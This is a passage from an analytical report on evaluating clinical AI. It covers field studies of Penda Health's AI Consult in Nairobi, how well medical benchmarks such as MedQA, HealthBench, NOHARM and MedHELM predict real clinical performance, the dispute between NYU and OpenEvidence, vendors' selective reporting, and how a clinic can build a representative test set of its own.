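### Advising clinicians

Clinicians should be better than the public at recognizing bad advice. Evidence on this comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who can diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to comment on the officer's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a first version, introduced in February 2024, that gave feedback only when a clinician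 asked for it.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used that version. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits and contained invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. Several errors came from how busy people write notes. The model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is at about 1,800 metres, where the air contains less oxygen. Exam questions rarely contain unexplained local abbreviations, so a high exam score is weak evidence that a model can read such notes.

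The officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the officer's final notes included at least part of it in 67 of these. The reviewers also found safety concerns in 547 of the initial notes, most often an unsuitable drug. The tool's advice reduced the risk in 118 visits. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

The tool helped in 118 visits and made 67 worse. But officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while only about a fifth of the risks in their own notes were reduced. Agweyu and colleagues regard this imbalance as a problem to fix before wider use. The notes are an imperfect record, because an officer may have acted on advice without writing it down, or had a good reason to ignore it, such as a drug being out of stock.

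The reviewed visits were also a selected group. Officers used the tool in 47% of consultations, and the review covered only those in which they had chosen its longest form of feedback. They may have chosen it mainly when they were unsure, in which case the initial notes would contain more problems than notes from an average visit.

A later version of AI Consult comments automatically while the officer types, so it can flag problems the officer hasn't noticed and wouldn't ask about. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until an alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A vignette that asked what was wrong with the boy's heart would have left out the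 most useful step, which was noticing that his heart needed checking.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the automatic version in a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Independent experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

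The result probably changes direction after adjustment because of case mix. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the control group, and other clinics were also unevenly split. If failure rates differ between clinics, the unadjusted comparison partly measures where the patients were treated. Kitagawa's method addresses the same problem.

The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. There are at least three reasons why this might not have led to a clear difference in patients' health:

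- Most people who visit these clinics recover anyway. With a failure rate of 2%, even perfect advice could have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.
- Fourteen days is too short for some benefits. Finding a heart defect like the boy's might prevent a crisis years later without affecting this measure.
- Officers often didn't follow the advice fully. In 1,000 visits that triggered the tool's most serious alerts, experts considered 918 of its responses safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice completely in 195 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

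The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of those 1,000 visits. Better explanations or fewer alerts might therefore help more than a model with a higher benchmark score.

The trial's results make a large effect on treatment failure unlikely in either direction. They are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would be even harder and, according to Agweyu and colleagues, would take a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

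## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on clinical work

A hospital may use a benchmark to estimate how often a model will be right in use, or to choose the most accurate of several models. A benchmark can be useful for one purpose but not the other. Suppose three models score 95%, 90% and 85% on an exam, but 60%, 55% and 50% on the hospital's own cases. The exam ranks the models correctly, so the hospital could use it to choose the best one, but it overstates each model's accuracy on those cases by 35 points.

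Researchers usually compare rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, however high or low the scores are. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, compares 23 models on multiple-choice and open-ended answers. On questions about clinical content, the rank correlation between the two formats was 0.88, although every model scored lower on the open-ended version. This comparison favours agreement, because both formats test the same task on the same kind of record.

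A correlation also depends on which models are included. Nearly any test can tell a tiny model from a leading one, but hospitals choose among models that are close together. If the correlation (in its ordinary, linear form) is *r* across all models, and a shortlist's scores are only *u* times as spread out, the standard formula for the correlation within the shortlist is

*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

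With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the result is 0.32. A benchmark that ranks the whole market well may therefore be unreliable for choosing among the best three models. The dementia questions discussed earlier showed a similar drop, from 0.68 across 33 models to 0.27 within one group of 15.

### MedQA and 168 published studies

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) compared benchmark scores with published tests of language models on clinical tasks. They searched for studies from January 2023 to early January 2025 that had tested at least three models, and kept 168, with 702 results from 85 models. Of the 15 benchmarks they considered, MedQA had the highest rank correlation with these results, at 0.59. The average correlation between pairs of medical benchmarks was 0.79.

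Kendall's correlation between MedQA and the clinical tasks was 0.52, which means that they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. Two medical benchmarks agreed on about 84% of pairs.

Kim and Yoon describe the 702 results as performance in "real-world clinical settings", but most came from written tests. Vignettes supplied 38.6% of them, quizzes 22.8% and board exams 16.2%. Two-thirds (66%) came from multiple-choice questions and the rest from human ratings. The 0.59 is therefore mainly a measure of how well one exam predicts other exams and written cases. The correlation was highest for the sources most like MedQA:

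| Source of the clinical results | Tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 20 | 0.66 |
| Frequently asked questions | 8 | 0.58 |
| Clinical vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

The correlation also varied by type of task. It was 0.80 for choosing treatments and 0.70 for diagnosis, but 0.52 for answering patients, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. These figures are rough. The treatment figure comes from five tasks, and the average task included only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so if two models happened to swap ranks in one study, an average over five tasks could change noticeably.

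Comparing 0.59 with 0.79 is also unfair because the clinical studies tested so few models. A typical study compared three or four, and some used as few as 20 cases. For the correlations among benchmarks, Kim and Yoon had scores from 138 models of very different sizes. Chance errors and a narrower range of models both tend to lower a correlation, so MedQA may predict results on exam-like tasks better than 0.59 suggests. It is much less certain how well MedQA predicts work with patients, because the data include so little of that work.

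Gaps in the data add some uncertainty. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from each model's other scores. When they hid known scores and estimated those, the average error was about 2 points. Where a study didn't say which version of a commercial model it had used, Kim and Yoon assumed it was the newest one available at the time.

Tests with no medical content predicted the clinical results almost as well as MedQA. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of about 0.54 with those results, the same as MedMCQA, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of about 0.52. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, and much of MedQA's predictive power probably comes from this general ability. If so, MedQA would be less useful for choosing between two models that are about equally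 capable overall, even if one of them knows more medicine.

### Exam questions matched to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes, which are closer to clinical work than most of Kim and Yoon's data. They found the notes by searching a large academic medical centre's records for the standard code of the drug or diagnosis in the correct answer. Each question shares a topic with its ten notes, so a different mix of topics can't explain much of the gap between scores on the questions and on the notes. Most of the gap must come from the notes' difficulty and their format, which has no answer options.

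Their measure, α, is a model's accuracy on the notes whose matching exam question it answered correctly:

α = P(correct on the note | correct on the question).

The table gives their results for seven models. All but GPT-4 and Llama 3 came from a public leaderboard of medical models. The last column is calculated from the other three. If *a* is the accuracy on MedQA, *n* the accuracy on all notes, and α the accuracy on the notes behind correctly answered questions, then accuracy on the notes behind wrongly answered questions is (*n* − *a*α)/(1 − *a*). Rounding in the published figures could change this value by up to about 5 points.

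| Model | MedQA | All notes | Notes, question right (α) | Notes, question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compare α, a model's accuracy on notes whose matching exam question it answered correctly, with its accuracy on all notes. They find little improvement and conclude that a correct exam answer is a weak sign of success on similar patients. But the notes used to calculate α are also counted in the figure for all notes. When a model answers three-quarters of the questions correctly, those notes make up three-quarters of the total, so the two figures can't be far apart. Comparing α with accuracy on notes whose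 matching question the model got wrong is more favourable to MedQA. PMY MedLlama got 45% of notes right when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 9% when it hadn't. For most of the models, a correct exam answer gave some indication of performance on notes on the same topic, with GPT-4 the clearest exception.

MedQA scores were a poor guide to how accurate the models would be on the notes. Accuracy was lower on the notes than on MedQA by 6 points for Llama 3 and 43 points for GPT-4, so no single correction could turn an exam score into an estimate of accuracy on the notes.

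The benchmark did no better at ranking the models. The paper's text describes a "modest correlation" between the two sets of scores, but the rank correlation calculated from its table is about zero. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the result is compatible with Kim and Yoon's 0.59. The text also describes GPT-4 as first on MedQA, but PMY MedLlama ranks above it in the table.

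GPT-4's many missing answers add to the uncertainty, because an empty reply doesn't show whether the model could have produced the correct diagnosis. GPT-4 strongly influences any conclusion about rankings because it has one of the highest exam scores and one of the lowest scores on the notes.

Matching exam questions to real cases by answer alone is crude because it ignores how difficult each case is. The doctor's plan is also an imperfect answer key, since another doctor might reasonably have chosen a different drug. Alaa and colleagues suggest that clinicians help define when an exam question and a real case are similar enough to compare.

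The team separately compared the content of MedQA and the notes by sorting each item into one of 15 clinical scenarios, such as diagnosis or the side effects of treatment, and using software to count the medical concepts in the text. They found that MedQA emphasizes diagnosis and that the notes mention far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. These irrelevant details could explain part of the drop in accuracy, and testing the models again without them would show how much.

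### Scores from different tests

The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) covers 39 medical benchmarks, of which it classes 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on US licensing questions, but the review reports scores of 45–69% on practice benchmarks. It concludes that exam scores are a misleading measure of clinical readiness.

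That conclusion may be right, but the two ranges are weak evidence for it, because they come from different tests with different scoring rules. The review gives three main examples of practice benchmarks:

- DiagnosisArena (45.8%) uses 1,113 cases from ten leading medical journals, which tend to publish unusual patients.
- HealthBench (60%) awards points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. A model can answer every question sensibly and still lose points for leaving things out.
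- MedAgentBench (69.7%) makes a model carry out tasks in a simulated hospital record system, so it also tests the use of software.

A model cannot earn 25% on any of these tests by guessing. With a very hard licensing exam and a very easy simulation, the gap could reverse without any change in the models. Because of these differences, the reviewers did not pool the scores, but readers may still subtract one headline range from the other.

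The ranges also depend on how the review sorted benchmarks into tests of knowledge and tests of practice. It counts MedBullets as a test of practice, though its questions imitate the US licensing exam, and the best model scored 89.1% on it in September 2026. It counts the Swedish licensing exam as practice but the Korean one as knowledge. For CSEDB, another practice benchmark, the review itself reports top scores of 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness, both far above 69%.

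To isolate the effect of selection, a comparison must keep the models, format and scoring rule the same and change only the choice of items. An experiment can similarly isolate the effect of format by keeping the cases the same and changing how the model receives them. In one such experiment cited in the review, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in multi-turn conversations. This drop is better evidence of a gap between knowledge and practice than the two ranges are.

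### Exam scores and harmful advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, examined whether common benchmarks predict how safe a model's recommendations are. Their benchmark, NOHARM, consists of 100 written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases by how much harm taking or omitting each one would do.

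The Safety score counts a mild error as 1, a moderate one as 5 and a severe one as 25, capped at 25 per case. A case with one severe error scores zero, and a case with two moderate errors scores 1 − 10/25, or 60%. Wu and colleagues also measured Completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every important action, and Restraint, the share of its recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable.

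Across 31 models, only two of the outside benchmarks had a statistically significant correlation with Safety, and none predicted Completeness. The two were GPQA-Diamond (correlation 0.61), a set of difficult science questions, and LMArena (0.64), where members of the public vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each accounts for around 40% of the variation in Safety.

MedQA scores correlated significantly only with Restraint (0.51). More Restraint is not always better for patients, because Safety was highest at intermediate levels. The most restrained model, o3-mini, was also the least complete, recommending all the important actions in only 28% of cases. Omissions caused 77% of the severe errors. A multiple-choice exam can hardly measure omissions, because its options include the test that the model might otherwise have failed to order.

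MedQA and Safety scores may still be related, even though Wu and colleagues found no correlation between them. They took the outside scores from public leaderboards and corrected for the number of comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But a buyer would have had no good evidence for using MedQA to find the safest model.

For NOHARM, physicians picked 149 recent consultations with enough detail and clinical significance from a database of 16,399, and any specialist reviewer could veto a case. Reviewers made small changes or added missing details in 61% of cases. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties, regardless of how often doctors consult each specialty. Wu and colleagues describe the problems as "slightly perplexing" and say the results may not apply to hospital patients or to straightforward visits. Still, the questions came from doctors who wanted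 an answer, which is true of very few benchmarks.

The best model made severe errors in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. On a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on Safety than ten internists who could search the internet but not use AI. A model can therefore make serious errors at a rate that couldn't be predicted from exam scores and still be safer than physicians working without AI.

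### Questions on which experts disagree

Script concordance tests measure the ability to adjust a judgement when new information arrives, which licensing exams also leave out. The test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis or plan, then learns one more fact and rates how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the plan, usually from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and answers that fewer of them chose earn partial credit.

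Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung of a patient with chest pain, then learns that the patient has a swollen calf. Of ten panel members, six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Each answer's score is its number of votes divided by the six votes for the most popular answer, so +1 scores 1, +2 scores 3/6 and 0 scores 1/6. A model that always moves to the extremes would choose +2 and lose half a point, even though it moved in the right direction.

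McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested language models with script concordance tests in a study published in *NEJM AI*. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that newer models have improved on knowledge benchmarks without improving consistently at complex decisions. Script concordance tests still use written cases, and a high score shows agreement with one panel, which may be wrong. They usefully supplement exams because they include the uncertain cases that exams remove.

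### General models and specialist tools

A dispute in 2026 showed how much a ranking can depend on where the questions come from. Many doctors use OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools built for clinicians. In June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing the two tools with three general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the argument that followed. The general models did better on both public benchmarks, according to figures in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* and The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*.

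| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

OpenEvidence objected that the general models had seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. Such exposure probably explains only part of the gap on MedQA. An effect as large as the one Nananukul and Kejriwal measured would add about 2 points to a total score, and Gemini scored almost 8 points higher than OpenEvidence.

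The company's second complaint was that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski quotes its example of an answer that scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. A stronger objection is that HealthBench has the wrong mix of questions for these tools. The Apple researchers found that about three-quarters of its conversations come from members of the public, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate are meant for clinicians. GPT-5.2 also comes from the company that made HealthBench. It finished behind Gemini on MedQA but came first on HealthBench by almost 9 points.

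Three AI models marked the answers, which worried the journal's peer reviewers. According to Kucharski, one concern was that benchmark design, scoring and model training "share institutional and methodological lineage". The NYU team responded by adding a third test with 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve assessed each answer without knowing which system had written it, and ranked the answers on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The general models again did better.

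Two outside researchers whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, considered this the most convincing part of the study. The questions were unpublished, so no model could have been trained on the answers, and physicians did the judging instead of AI models. Ghassemi noted that general models also write more fluently, which may have improved their rankings. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous reference standard, and said the sample was impossible to reproduce because the team had released only some of the questions.

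Dennstädt reports in *Medicine* that the questions came from physicians using a version of GPT at NYU Langone. Doctors may send different questions to different tools. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, the questions sent to GPT will include more of the cases that suit general models.

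*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence, along with 187 from HealthBench. In blinded comparisons, 149 physicians judged answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The study seems to be the preprint that Spichak describes as finding OpenEvidence better than the general models. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who compared the answers.

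Each type of tool outperformed the other on questions from its own users. Selection by users could produce this result even if both teams worked honestly, because people keep sending a tool the questions it answers well. Funding, the choice of judges and newer versions of the systems could also have contributed. A blinded comparison of all the systems on both sets of questions, with the same judges, could distinguish between these explanations. If the ranking still depended on the source of the questions, a hospital would have to find out which set was more like its own doctors' questions.

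OpenEvidence also accused the NYU team of not disclosing that it had wanted access to the company's software to build a competing product. Oermann told Spichak that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests as required and stood by the study. Both sides may have had reasons to prefer one set of tests, but the peer reviewers who asked for the additional one had no product in the comparison.

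In The Jerusalem Post, the oncologist Ido Wolf summed up the NYU results as "General models won on all parameters". General models did lead on all three tests, but that would be a poor reason for a hospital to cancel its subscription to a reference tool, because none of the tests measured whether doctors found the right dose faster or whether patients did better.

### Choosing which results to publish

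OpenEvidence had itself relied on exam scores, announcing in the summer of 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the result had been bad. A company that publishes good results and finds fault with the tests behind bad ones can give a misleading picture even if every criticism is accurate.

After a revised version of NOHARM appeared in July 2026, at least three competing companies announced favourable results. Mullie (2026) wrote that his company's tool, Doximity Ask, had ranked first for safety. AMBOSS (2026) called its own tool, LiSA, the most accurate and complete clinical AI in the benchmark, ahead of Doximity Ask and OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence (2026) said that physicians in the study who were free to consult any tool had chosen OpenEvidence more often than all other external chatbots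 combined.

All three statements can be true because they rely on different measures. Doximity chose the measure of harm, AMBOSS chose accuracy and completeness and compared only clinical tools, and OpenEvidence reported how often people used its product, which measures popularity. Someone who read only one announcement would reach a different conclusion about which tool was best depending on which one they read.

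A tool can rank first on some measures by chance. If four equally good tools are ranked on three independent measures, each has a 58% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.75³). With ten measures, the chance rises to 94%. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures, but companies can raise their chances by choosing among specialties, comparison groups and versions of their product. In the first version of NOHARM, the five models with the fewest cases of severe harm were statistically indistinguishable, so ranking first could mean very little even without selective reporting.

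Wu and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that shows every system's results on the same set of measures. If a company announces only some of its results, a hospital can look up the rest there. Most exam scores in press releases have no such list behind them, so a reader can't tell whether the company ran one test or twenty.

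## Building a question set for a stated clinical use

A clinic can test how well a model would handle its work by using a sample of that work. The sampling follows ordinary survey practice, and most of the effort goes into finding the cases and agreeing on the right answers. Suppose a general practice receives 50,000 patient messages a year through its website and wants a model to draft the replies.

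### Stating the claim and listing the cases

The practice must first write down what the score is meant to show. "The model is good at answering patients" is too vague to guide the choice of questions. A better claim would be that a doctor could safely send at least 95% of the drafts to registered adult patients after a brief check. That wording excludes children, telephone calls and any service where nobody reads the drafts.

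The next step is to find a list of all the cases the claim covers, called a sampling frame. The practice can use a full year of its message log, so that the list covers both hay fever and flu seasons. An emergency department should use its register of arrivals, because a list of admissions leaves out the patients the department sent home.

Even a complete log can miss patients who find the website difficult and telephone instead. People may also write more often, or about different things, once replies arrive within minutes, so the practice would need a fresh sample a few months after launch.

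Privacy is harder to deal with. The practice can keep the messages on its own systems and test only the models that its data rules allow, but then outsiders can't check the test. To publish the messages, it would have to remove details that could identify patients, but the right answer may depend on one of those details, such as an unusual job or a rare disease. Invented messages avoid this problem, but they don't show how often each kind of request occurs.

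### Sampling by type and oversampling rare dangers

The practice then sorts the messages into question types. A language model can do the first labelling, as one did for the query profiles of public benchmarks. The practice should draw messages at random within each type, because doctors who pick examples from memory tend to pick unusual ones.

Random sampling works badly for rare dangers. If 0.4% of the messages concern suicide, 1,000 random messages will contain about four of them. Suppose the model fails on a share *f* of such messages. The probability that it handles all of *n* independent messages correctly is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which this probability drops to 5%, or

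*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Suicide messages tested, no failures | Random messages needed to find them | Upper 95% limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 60 | 15,000 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 50,000 | 1.5% |

A model that handled all four messages perfectly could still fail on half of such messages in use. Getting 200 of them would take the practice's whole log for the year, so the practice has to search for them separately. Searching for the word "suicide" would find the most explicit messages but miss the patient who "can't see the point any more". A better method would be to have a language model flag anything that might be relevant and have doctors read the flagged messages. The doctors should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages to estimate how many relevant ones the flagging model missed.

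The 200 messages should also come from 200 different situations. If the practice instead wrote 20 versions of each of ten scenarios, and the intraclass correlation were 0.5, the messages would give only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and the limit would be about 15%.

Researchers can correct for oversampling later only if the set's builders record how often each type occurs in the full list. Hisada and colleagues warn, for example, that their hand-picked Japanese consultations can't be used to estimate proportions across all clinical fields.

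### Fixing the reference answers

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the reply the practice's own doctor sent. But these replies can contain mistakes, and a model that repeated them would score well. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, more than a third of the initial notes raised safety concerns. A diagnosis confirmed later is more reliable, though most messages to a general practice never lead to one.

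Two or three doctors can independently write down the acceptable replies before they see any model's answer, then discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, the practice should keep the item and accept more than one answer, because dropping such items would remove the uncertain cases. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, also recommend acceptable ranges of practice instead of one fixed answer. They suggest basing these ranges on expert consensus, guidelines, simulated encounters and, where appropriate, observed care.

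But a range of accepted answers can be too wide. For example, the ChatGPT Health scenarios that allowed either of the two most urgent options could hardly reveal a failure. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* accepts different decisions only if the reasoning is safe, based on evidence and suited to the context. Judging the reasoning takes more of a doctor's time than checking whether two answer letters match.

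Published evidence can supply some of the reference answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) bases its answers on Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies. This works for questions about whether a treatment is effective, but not for questions about whether a particular patient should be seen today.

Three doctors who each spend five minutes on each of 1,200 messages need 300 hours in total, which is too much for one practice but manageable for a group of 30 practices. Reviewing 300 ordinary messages would take 75 hours and still be enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 3.4 points.

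### Reporting each type, then weighting

Suppose the finished test has 1,000 ordinary messages, of which the model handles 950 correctly, and 200 about suicide, of which it handles 180 correctly. The raw score is 94.2%. Reweighting the suicide messages to their true share of 0.4% gives 95.0%, which is the better estimate of accuracy across all messages.

If the model had failed on all 200 suicide messages, the reweighted score would still be 94.6%. The practice therefore needs to see the result for each message type before averaging, and it should set a separate failure limit for each dangerous type in advance. A failure rate of 10% on suicide messages would mean about 20 bad drafts a year to people who may be at risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how reliably a doctor would catch them.

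### Keeping the test current and comparable

Once items are public, they can end up in training data. Private items can leak too, because the practice has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. The practice therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them. Replacing the items regularly solves this problem but makes scores harder to compare over time. If the score rises from 90% to 93% after a change of items, the model may have improved or the new messages may be easier.

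One solution is to keep part of the test fixed and private and renew the rest each year. Running a previously tested model on the new items shows whether they are easier than the ones they replaced. The fixed part also needs checking, since a change in clinical guidelines can make a reference answer wrong.

### HealthBench

The best-known public benchmarks follow only some of these steps. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for scoring the replies. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and each one met adds or subtracts points. According to *EvidenceAgentBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

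HealthBench's main omission is a list of real requests. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compares its design with HealthBench's, describes the HealthBench conversations as largely model-generated, with some prompts based on search queries or on attempts to make models fail. OpenAI, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, says the conversations resemble real use but were also "selected for difficulty". A HealthBench score therefore doesn't measure the share of users who get a good answer.

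OpenAI also publishes two subsets. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes Consensus as the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive criterion that reflects physician consensus, and Hard as 1,000 conversations that leading models found especially difficult. OpenAI reports these scores for two older models:

| Set | GPT-5 with reasoning | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 95.7% | 88.7% | 7.0 points |
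| All conversations | 67.2% | 32.0% | 35.2 points |
| Hard | 46.2% | 0.0% | 46.2 points |

A company could accurately describe GPT-5 as slightly or vastly better than GPT-4o, depending on which subset it reports. GPT-4o's replies may have contained useful information despite its score of zero, because penalties can cancel the points a reply earns.

Selecting for difficulty may also have changed the case mix. *RubricsTree* (2026), which tested a consumer health assistant, kept 362 of the 1,000 Hard conversations as suitable user-facing queries. In the Apple study, about 74% of all HealthBench conversations came from members of the public. The two studies may have used different criteria, but someone choosing a consumer chatbot shouldn't assume that Hard has the same mix of conversations as the full benchmark.

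OpenAI built HealthBench Professional from chats with real clinicians. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the benchmark's 525 tasks came from 15,079 candidate conversations. Only about one in 29 was kept, so the selection rule matters a great deal. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampling as adversarial and based on difficulty. The chats are closer to real use than invented conversations are, but the selection again favours unusual requests.

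A clinic could add its own conversations to HealthBench, but doctors would need to write new criteria for them. Vatanparvar and colleagues report that only 14% of the criteria can be reused across conversations. Criteria written for a single conversation can catch errors that general ones would miss, such as the wrong dose for a particular patient.

### MedHELM

For *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) first listed medical tasks and then looked for questions to match them. One clinician helped sort the tasks found in a published review, and 29 clinicians in 14 specialties commented on the result. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, from checking drug interactions to sending patients reminders.

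The first version covered all 22 subcategories with 35 benchmarks, and the journal version has 37 evaluations, but neither covers all 121 tasks. Fifteen subcategories have only one benchmark each, and Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about those subcategories.

The list also doesn't include how often people do each task. MedHELM's overall average counts every benchmark equally, so in the first version clinical decision support, with ten benchmarks, had twice the weight of administration, with five. The general practice in the example would do better to use the results on patient communication instead of the average.

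Models scored 0.76–0.89 on patient communication and 0.53–0.63 on administration. The gap partly reflects the scoring, because a jury of three language models rated free-text replies on a five-point scale, while tasks such as assigning billing codes required answers that matched a reference. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, this check covered only 56 replies, and the 95% interval for the jury's agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

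Some reference answers drawn from hospital records wrongly included facts that the models had not received. Excluding the suspect answers did not change the models' rankings. A clinic that writes questions from its own records should check for the same fault, which could matter more in a small question set.

Fourteen of the 35 datasets are private, which protects patients and keeps the items out of training data but prevents other researchers from inspecting them. Running all 35 benchmarks on nine models cost at most $11,739. Testing another model on an existing question set takes few resources compared with the doctors' time needed to build the set.

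### Questions generated from a guideline

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians decided what to reward, and by how much, without an explicit link to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its scoring criteria from guidelines instead. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) generates the questions themselves from a guideline, the World Health Organization's 80-page handbook for treating sick children, which health workers in many poorer countries use.

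A physician with paediatric training turned the handbook's flowcharts into a network of more than 300 links between conditions, symptoms, treatments, follow-up times and levels of severity. The team had first tried to extract the links automatically, but the software missed conditions that the flowcharts express through colours and branching paths. Once the network was built, software turned the links into multiple-choice questions, with wrong options drawn from other conditions in the same age group. For example, the link between "some dehydration" and its follow-up time became a question about when a three-year-old should return.

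Lundin and colleagues can list every relationship they encoded and show that the test covers it, which no collection of exam questions allows. They can also generate new questions when the guideline changes. Varying the wording and the child's age makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised questions. Models may still have learned the handbook itself, but that is an advantage in a tool that is supposed to follow it.

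A question set can cover a whole guideline without being a representative sample of sick children, because the network contains each link once, however many children have the condition. Of the 432 questions in the study, 130 are about treatment and only 29 about follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 72% overall, but would have scored about 68% and 66% if the five question types counted equally. A clinic could use its own attendance figures to weight the questions more usefully.

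The wording of the questions also affected the scores. One version of the follow-up question had the lowest accuracy for every model, between 14% and 57%. In another example, the correct answer is "Very Severe Disease" and one of the wrong options is "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease", so an error there may reflect the handbook's labels more than a misunderstanding of the child's illness. No health workers took the test, and one physician both built the network and reviewed the questions. Testing a few experienced health workers on the same questions would help show how much of the 28% shortfall in accuracy is due to the models rather than the questions.

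### PatientAgentBench

Amazon's PatientAgentBench tests models that can act for patients, for instance by booking appointments or requesting repeat prescriptions. For each case, software draws a condition, severity, task, age and other attributes at random, using weights that anyone can change. A language model then writes the patient's record and story. Another model plays the patient in a conversation of up to 15 turns, and the tested model can use 15 simulated tools.

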